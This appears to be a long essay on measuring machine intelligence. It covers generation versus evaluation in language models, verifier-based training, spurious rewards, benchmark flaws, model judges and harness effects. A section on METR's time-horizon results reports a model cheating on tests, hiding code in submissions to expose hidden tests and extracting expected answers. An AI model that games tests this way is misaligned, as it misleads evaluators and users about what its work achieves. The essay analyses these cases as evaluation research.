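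The locksmith who feels each wheel needs 22 tries partly because he is skilled and partly because the lock gives a little when a wheel is right. His score therefore depends on the evaluator as well as on him, and the ratio does not show how much each contributed.

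## Generating and evaluating in language models, 2022 to 2026

Generating and evaluating are easier to separate in language models than in the locksmith's case, because the same network can do both. It can answer a question and, with a different prompt, judge whether an answer is right. Researchers can therefore measure the two abilities separately and see how much they differ.

### Choosing the better of two summaries

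In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer questions, classify answers as flawed or not, and write critiques explaining the flaws. In the main task, the model summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

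To compare writing with judging, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and pick the one it rated less likely to have a flaw. They then compared its pick with one of the two answers chosen at random. A model that picks at random wins half of these comparisons. A perfect judge wins 75%, because half the time the random answer is the one it picked, which counts as half a win, and it wins the other half outright.

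The models consistently did better than chance, except on tasks they could not do at all. This gives some support to the moderate form of the evaluation thesis, since selection improved the output while the generator stayed the same. But a judge can only pick from what the generator produces. If both summaries leave out the video game, the selected summary will too.

Saunders and colleagues also used the critiques to judge answers, rejecting an answer if a critique of it was valid and serious. This worked better than the model's plain verdicts on addition and reading comprehension but worse on summaries, so the verdicts on summaries must have drawn on something that the critiques left out. That may have been criteria that are hard to put into words, much as Poincaré observed that mathematicians can barely state the rules by which they choose. The researchers suggest that a model may instead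 respond to a writing style that often goes with flawed answers, without detecting any flaw.

The critiques also helped people. Reviewers found deliberately planted flaws in summaries 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. But the researchers warn that evaluating is not always easier than generating. For example, to check a plan for dealing with climate change, we might have to answer difficult economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

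### Writing well and choosing badly

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two now-outdated OpenAI models, on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and people judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to select the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at selecting.

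The models did especially badly when the wrong options were subtle. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then, when asked about it, said they had sketched only one design.

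The two studies are compatible, because Saunders and colleagues compared a model's judging with its own writing, while West and colleagues compared a model's judging with people's. Suppose a model scores 60% at writing and 70% at selecting, and people score 50% and 95%. The model selects better than it writes, but it still selects worse than people, even though it writes better than they do. Writing and selection scores are hard to compare directly, because a writing test accepts many different responses, while a selection test has one right answer and its designers can make the wrong answers as similar to it as they like.

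GPT-4 wrote better than it judged, which could count against the moderate form or could mean that GPT-4 was less intelligent than its writing suggested. The second conclusion makes sense only if judgment matters more than writing. Binet reasoned this way when he worried more about absurd answers than about ordinary errors. The experiment can't settle which conclusion is right, because each depends on how much weight we already give to judgment.

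### How much filtering helps

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from filtering its answers. In simplified notation, their generation-verification gap is:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the share that are correct. Suppose f writes 100 answers and 40 are right. If g keeps 50 answers, 30 of them right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, which here is 60 points, so the result is a third.

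A checker that approves everything has a gap of zero, but so does a perfect checker if all 100 answers are the same and correct. The formula therefore measures how much a checker improves a particular generator's results, not how good the checker is by itself. In tests that paired different models, the gap was larger with better checkers and smaller with better generators, because their remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

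The following results are for three sizes of Qwen-2, a family of models from Alibaba. The trivia gains come from one of the filtering methods tested.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Gain from filtering | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

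The Sudoku puzzles had only four rows and four columns, and a few lines of code can check a solution by confirming that each number appears once in every row, column and block. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer many trivia questions, but it gained nothing from checking its own Sudoku solutions. A trivial evaluator therefore beats a far more capable system at this kind of judgment, which is further evidence against the strong form.

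The smallest models also gained nothing from most ways of checking their answers to mathematics problems, even though they got some of the problems right. This may challenge the weak form, because these models produce correct answers without being able to evaluate them usefully. But few people would call these models plainly intelligent. They also evaluate in one sense, because they have to rank possible next words to write anything.

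Song and colleagues then trained models on the models' own filtered answers and repeated the process. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognise unusual correct answers. Ashby had held that nothing can select better than chance without receiving information, and these models received none from outside.

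### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Song and colleagues thought trivia offered no gap between generating and evaluating because a model either has or hasn't learned a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching eight models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text contained no questions, only statements. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they learned to name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure much sooner than the ability to tell it from a wrong one.

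Binet had noticed the same pattern in people with aphasia, who found it harder to name things than to point to them. We would expect this pattern if producing an answer depends on being able to recognise it, so it fits the weak form. But it doesn't prove that dependence, because answering yes or no may require less detailed knowledge than producing a name.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one, but when asked whether each cure was right, they said yes to both the old and the new. Their evaluations again failed to match the answers they generated, this time because they still accepted the outdated cure. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

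The gap also appears in much larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap, because guessing yes or no would be right half the time, while guessing a score would almost never be right. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect accuracy as 100%, the 84% becomes 68%.

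These results don't necessarily contradict those on trivia, because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had models check their own answers. A model that has learned the wrong capital of a country may both give that answer and approve it.

### Models that mark other models' answers

Researchers often use one language model to mark another's answers because it is much cheaper than paying people. Such a judge is a promising example for a defender of the strong form because, unlike a padlock, it can evaluate almost anything that can be put into words, and so meets the requirement of breadth.

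How well a language model evaluates depends on the question. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) had a model read 100 attempts at mathematics problems and decide whether each mostly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the model's agreement with two human readers was 0.94, and the readers' agreement with each other was 0.96.

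Legal reasoning is harder to mark. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed a model's marks on 50 appeal cases, and the correlations ranged from about 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for the verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 between the marks of three model judges and the average marks of three people on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. However, the models ranked the three tested methods in the same order as the people.

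In that study, agreement on how comprehensive the answers were was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people. The judges could still be wrong, since they could agree by making the same mistakes. But the people agreed so little that their average is a poor standard, so the judges' errors do not fully explain the weak correlations.

Model judges also make mistakes that simpler evaluators don't. When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order can change its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicted these changes from activity inside four models before they gave a verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that verdicts also vary with the wording of the instructions. A padlock can check only codes, but whether it opens never depends on which code was tried before. The strong form therefore needs a standard for how reliable an evaluator must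 be, as well as how broad.

### Training with a simple rule

Such errors matter more in training, because a model can learn to get high marks from a faulty judge without giving better answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this problem by using a simple rule in place of a model judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, giving its reasoning first and the final answer in a fixed format.
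2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and rewards those that match. For programming problems, it runs tests on the code.
3. It subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This example omits a second reward, for following the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

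R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The rule did not change, and the model takes the test without it, so the gain must be in the model. This is strong evidence against the strong form, because the perfect evaluator was very simple.

The moderate form fits the evidence better. During training, R1-Zero's answers became longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. An intermediate version interrupted its algebra with the word "wait" and went back over its steps. A defender can say that R1-Zero improved at mathematics by getting better at evaluating its own work. But the results show only that checking and accuracy increased together, not how much of the gain came from checking.

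The rule supplied little information. Training used about 5.3 million answers, and each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the verdicts together would take up less than a megabyte. This suggests that most of what R1-Zero needed was already in the model before this training, and that the verdicts helped select it.

### Random rewards

If training mostly selects abilities that a model already has, perhaps the verdicts don't need to be very good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the score gains they reported from different rewards on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

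| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An answer matching an incorrect solution | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which evaluate nothing, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a limit on how much each training step can change the model. Clipping affects some behaviours more than others, and it can strengthen those that were already common. Before this training, the model often reasoned by writing code, and on this account random rewards helped by making it do so more often.

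Other researchers suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model, could reconstruct 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

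The starting score may also have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as the original study, reports that a prompt unrelated to the problems raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain may come from learning how to take the test.

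However, leaks may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and considers the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on random text preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Coin tosses decided the rewards, yet accuracy on unseen problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random rewards can take training in different directions, and keeping only the best result reintroduces an evaluator.

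These studies weaken one argument for the moderate form, which is that evaluation must be the main part of intelligence because training with a verifier improves models so much. Most of the improvement on MATH-500 needed no verifier. But the model was small and had probably seen the benchmark, so this result doesn't show that DeepSeek's rule was unnecessary. Correct verdicts did make a difference on new problems.

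### Programs that improve by selection

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the verdicts to improve a collection of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the process:

1. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator that scores programs.
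2. The system selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores the results.
5. The best correct programs join the collection, and the process repeats.

For example, if the problem were to fit twenty equal circles into a square, the evaluator could check that none overlap and return their radius. The system also keeps a variety of programs, so that one early success doesn't stop it from finding better ideas.

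Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The limits concern how close to the shortest trip any fast method can guarantee to get, and they rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind from outside Google DeepMind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

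AlphaEvolve's design resembles Ashby's, but its changes are far from random. Random changes to a program's characters usually break it, whereas a language model mostly proposes changes that a programmer might try. As in Poincaré's correction, many of the worst combinations never appear. AlphaEvolve therefore depends on a good generator as well as an evaluator, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

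AlphaEvolve's evaluator can be a short program, but writing the right one may be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring methods that led it to valid solutions. This supports the moderate form better than the loop itself does, because much of the work left to people was deciding what should count as a good answer.

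### Are easy-to-check tasks the ones AI will master?

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general conclusion from such successes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (2025). He starts from the fact that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on the post, summarises his "verifier's law". The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if it meets five conditions:

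- There is an objectively right answer, or at least an objective difference between good and bad ones.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely matches the real quality of the answer.
- The check gives a graded score, so that it can rank answers.

Wei accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Writing an essay may take less time than confirming every fact in it. But people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing tests for a program or solving a problem in advance. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a solver can check directly from those that need an answer key. DeepSeek's mathematics problems needed an answer key, so somebody had to solve them before anyone could apply the rule.

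The law is about how to train AI, not about what intelligence is. If it is correct, it supports something like the weak form, since training would need an evaluator even if the finished system did not. But a task can be easy to check and still hard to learn. Factoring the product of two large primes, for example, meets the first four conditions but remains impractical. Wei can reply that the check gives no graded score, or that the task may not be solvable in practice.

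DeepSeek's rule didn't give a graded score for accuracy either, but it still worked because the model already got some answers right. At 15.6%, about one attempt in six succeeds, so a group of 16 will often include both right and wrong answers to learn from. Someone trying random codes on a padlock succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and a random guess at the factors of a 600-digit number will practically never succeed. If every attempt fails, they all get the same verdict and there is nothing to learn from, however easy the answer is to check.

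## What this means for measuring machine intelligence

A tester should measure different things under different definitions of intelligence. Suppose a company sells a program that finds faults in heating systems, and we want to know how intelligent it is.

| Intelligence as | What to measure | For the heating program |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating | Accuracy of judgment | How often it can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one |
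| Achieving goals | Results in many environments | How many kinds of heating system it gets working |
| Optimising efficiently | Results compared with their cost | How many faults it finds per dollar of computing |
| Learning efficiently | Experience needed to reach a given skill | How many worked examples it needs for a new type of boiler |

A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the company built in the repair manual for every existing boiler, the program may fix them all cheaply and still be useless when a new model comes out. Another program may recognise the right diagnosis whenever someone suggests it but rarely think of it on its own.

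### Making the Legg-Hutter measure usable

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, so in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) they suggested testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing the length of the shortest program for each environment with something computable. One candidate is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt score of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30, and a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 40. The tester can find the lowest Kt score by trial, because a program that has run for too long can no longer have the lowest score.

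*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) develops this idea into an "anytime" test. The test is meant to work for people, animals and machines of any speed and level of ability, and to give an approximate score whenever the tester stops.

A short test is reliable only if each environment provides information about the agent, so they set three conditions. An environment must discriminate between agents, which excludes games that give the same reward whatever the agent does. It must react immediately. Its expected score must also be balanced, so that the results can be combined fairly. For example, a tester could set the rewards and penalties so that random actions score zero on average. Legg and Hutter's measure gives even a stone a positive score, but in a game balanced this way, a positive average suggests that the agent is doing better than chance.

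The test also adapts to whoever is taking it. Suppose the environments range in difficulty from 1 to 40, and a mouse can cope with those up to 5 and a program with those up to 30. Most of a fixed test would be too hard for the mouse or too easy for the program. An adaptive test can start with easy environments, move up after a success and down after a failure, and soon settle near each one's limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did, which partly answers Hibbard's objection that harder questions deserve more weight. They define four versions of the test, two of which account for the agent's speed.

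The tester still has to choose the kind of environment. If the agent's actions affect its rewards but not what it observes next, the test measures prediction but not planning. Every environment also needs a rule that determines the reward, so the test covers only abilities that someone can write such a rule for.

### The evaluator inside every test

A rule that scores responses is an evaluator, and it can be trivial. Passing a test shows little if its evaluator is too crude. For example, if we tested burglars with a combination padlock and passed anyone who opened it, a locksmith who felt each wheel would pass, but so would a thief who had overheard the code or a child who made one lucky turn.

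Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, build a theory of testing on this point. They borrow the idea of pseudorandomness from computer science. In their example, two people toss a coin to decide who starts a game. The toss is random enough if the person calling it can only watch, but not if he has sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. They argue that a system is likewise intelligent only relative to an evaluator that cannot tell it from the real thing. They measure how well an evaluator can tell the two apart as follows:

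distinction = |Pr(e accepts g) − Pr(e accepts μ)|

Here g is the model and μ is a perfect source of acceptable answers. The evaluator, e, questions one of them over several rounds and can base each question on the earlier answers. It accepts if it concludes that it has been questioning μ. If e accepts the perfect source 98% of the time and the model 95% of the time, the distinction is 0.03, so the model passes with a tolerance of 0.05.

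An evaluator that accepts everything would approve even an inanimate object as a doctor, and its distinction is 1 − 1 = 0. An evaluator that rejects everything also has a distinction of zero, because it rejects even the perfect source.

The full definition of pseudointelligence compares two learners. One trains a model on examples of a capability, and the other trains an evaluator on separate examples of the same capability. The first learner is pseudointelligent relative to the second if, for every capability in a chosen set, the evaluator will very probably fail to tell the model from the perfect source. Murty and colleagues, like Chollet, therefore assess the process of acquiring skills as well as the finished skill.

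They conclude that anyone who calls a system intelligent should name the evaluator and the capabilities, and that developers who spend more on models should also spend more on evaluators. They don't accept the scores a model gives its own work as evidence of intelligence, but they would allow an evaluator of the same design that was trained on separate examples. They describe an ordinary benchmark as an evaluator that stores a set of questions and answers, picks a question at random and checks whether the response matches the stored answer. A model can pass this kind of test by learning shortcuts, and a lookup table of the stored answers would get full marks.

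This makes evaluation essential for recognising intelligence, but it doesn't support the evaluation thesis, because the tester supplies the evaluator and the system being tested might only produce answers.

### Judges who cannot tell the difference

Ng's definition also relies on judges, who compare a system's new examples of a concept with the originals. Each judge scores both sets, and the largest gap between any judge's two average scores must stay within a set tolerance. Suppose three judges give a set of genuine paintings average scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and give a program's imitations 0.88, 0.79 and 0.70. The gaps are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program fails only because of the third judge.

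If the only judge gives every picture 0.5, the gap is zero and any scribble passes. Ng deals with this by requiring the judges' margin of error to be smaller than the tolerance. The same requirement limits what we can learn from testing very good systems, because judges accurate to within 0.05 can't confirm a gap of 0.01 and so can't measure how far a system has surpassed them.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence*, uses indistinguishability to compare two agents, A and B. B talks, with equal probability, to either another copy of itself or A pretending to be B, and then guesses which it was. If B is right little more than half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. The test doesn't require an answer key. Mitropolsky argues that publicizing the test would improve it instead of spoiling it, because models that learn about it would ask each other better questions.

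The result depends heavily on how well B judges. Suppose B can prove difficult theorems but guesses at random when it has to identify the other agent. It will be right half the time whatever the other agent does, so even a padlock counts as at least as intelligent as B.

Mitropolsky also claims that any two agents are comparable, but this doesn't follow from the definition. If one agent speaks only Finnish and the other only Thai, each will recognise the other immediately, so neither will count as at least as intelligent as the other. It is also unclear whether the comparisons form a consistent ranking. In a consistent ranking, if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a restricted class of agents and a modified test.

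### Tests that fail correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects, shows how much a faulty evaluator can affect a score. The model receives a description of a bug and the existing code, then writes a change. It solves the problem if the changed code passes hidden tests.

OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove bad problems from an earlier one. In February 2026 it published an audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The auditors chose 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each. They found flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

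- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case they looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. But if no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

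Some models had inside information about the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the description did not, which it seemed to remember from the software's release notes. All three models the auditors questioned, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to do this. The tests therefore rejected correct programs from models that had worked out a solution, and favoured models that remembered the original one.

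OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

### Three figures for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it estimates the model succeeds half the time. It measures task length by how long people take to complete the task. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. The model itself may finish an eight-hour task much sooner, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

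In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

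Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest figure depends on a second evaluator, the method for detecting cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as success.

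We can't use a definition based on results to choose between the figures until we say what the goal was. Sol succeeded whenever it cheated without breaking anything if the goal was to pass the tests, but cheating achieved nothing if the goal was to write working software. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same optimisation power in both cases, because passing the hidden tests is equally improbable. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes more sense for predicting how useful a model will be, because an employer wants the software and not a passing score. But finding a flaw in a test can also take skill, so the rule may understate what the model can do.

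*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a newer METR report, covers tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

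Only the second task is evaluation in the narrow sense, so these results are weaker evidence that the models lack judgment than they seem. Designing an evaluation also means producing something new, so a model could fail because its ideas are poor or because it can't tell which are good. People also set the standard in both tasks. If experts disagree about a philosophical argument, a low score may partly reflect their disagreement, as it did when model judges marked legal reasoning.

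Automatic scoring also affects which tasks end up in a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, and that the results exaggerate how well AI copes with messy real work. He reports that inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's figures predicted. This isn't a controlled test, since staff choose which tasks to give the models, but it includes work that nobody has simplified for scoring.

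### One model in two harnesses

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the test. The harness shows the model the current situation and carries out its actions. It also determines what the model can remember from earlier steps.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's first benchmark, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline, so 50% doesn't mean a model solved half the games.

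ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
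|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points and cuts the cost by a third. In the Provider Adapter, no setting changes the score by more than about three points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

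Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, including any plans, after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

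Which score is right depends on what we count as the system, as did the answer to whether a language model with fixed weights can adapt. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple memory, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use, so it is better for predicting how a product will perform. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. We learn little from a score unless we know which harness produced it.

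In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The action count comes closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than the score does, because it measures how much experience the model needed in each game. However, the human baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

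Human baselines can mislead in other ways. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the environments, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true if different people solve different games. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault make this complaint about the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*. Its 100% figure meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle, while the average person solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted. They want benchmark designers to publish the whole range of human scores, or at least results for two groups of different ability.

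### One score or several

Even with a better evaluator, we would still have to decide whether to combine different abilities into a single score. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. It notes that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI do not always rank highest on LMArena, a benchmark based on users' preferences.

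One analysis identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests and keeps only the first. That assumption, generality, is that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks. The second, stability, is that a fixed set of tasks can represent the system's ability. The third, realism, is that a real underlying capacity explains its success.

They defend this choice with a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares for a fixed list of handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that works for all three sports. The third improves average performance across all three and succeeds. But the third engineer had polo on the list from the start, so the story shows that a longer list helps, but not that a list is unnecessary.

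Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the easiest tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1/S, where S measures how widely the successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is a task's difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes.

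This formula has a trivial case too. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. S² is 1/12 for the first and 1,000/12 for the second, so their generality scores are about 3.5 and 0.11. The weaker system scores about 32 times as high, although the stronger one can solve every task it can. The generality score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can solve.

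The same three researchers describe the wider disagreement in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, so it makes sense to combine scores and rank systems. Pluralists hold that there are several capacities, each tied to a particular setting, and would report them separately. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have walked, which works well in an open desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem by different methods, while a pluralist denies that it is the same problem.

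Pluralism also has trouble with trivial cases. If any strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and a thermostat in its room seems to be too. Realism avoids this problem only if someone can justify how much each task should count towards the total score. Testers can publish their results without settling the dispute by reporting a separate score for each task, which realists can then combine. If testers published only the total, pluralists couldn't recover the separate scores.

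### A report on the heating program

Suppose a tester plants one fault in each of 400 heating systems, so that the right diagnosis is known. Half of the systems use familiar boilers, and half use a type that came out after the program's training. In the generating test, the program gets the symptoms and outputs a diagnosis. In the judging test, it also gets a proposed diagnosis and labels it right or wrong. Half of the proposals are wrong, and are taken from real mistakes by apprentices because random wrong answers would be too easy to reject.

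The trivial baseline is a card with a fixed answer written on it: "stuck valve", the most common fault, for generating, and "correct" for judging. The last column rescales the program's score so that the relevant card gets 0% and a perfect system gets 100%. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Card | Apprentices | Experienced technicians | Program | Program, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
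| Generating, familiar boilers | 30% | 51% | 86% | 79% | 70% |
| Judging, familiar boilers | 50% | 65% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Generating, new boiler | 10% | 28% | 73% | 37% | 30% |
| Judging, new boiler | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Generating, new boiler, after ten worked examples | 10% | 37% | 82% | 55% | 50% |

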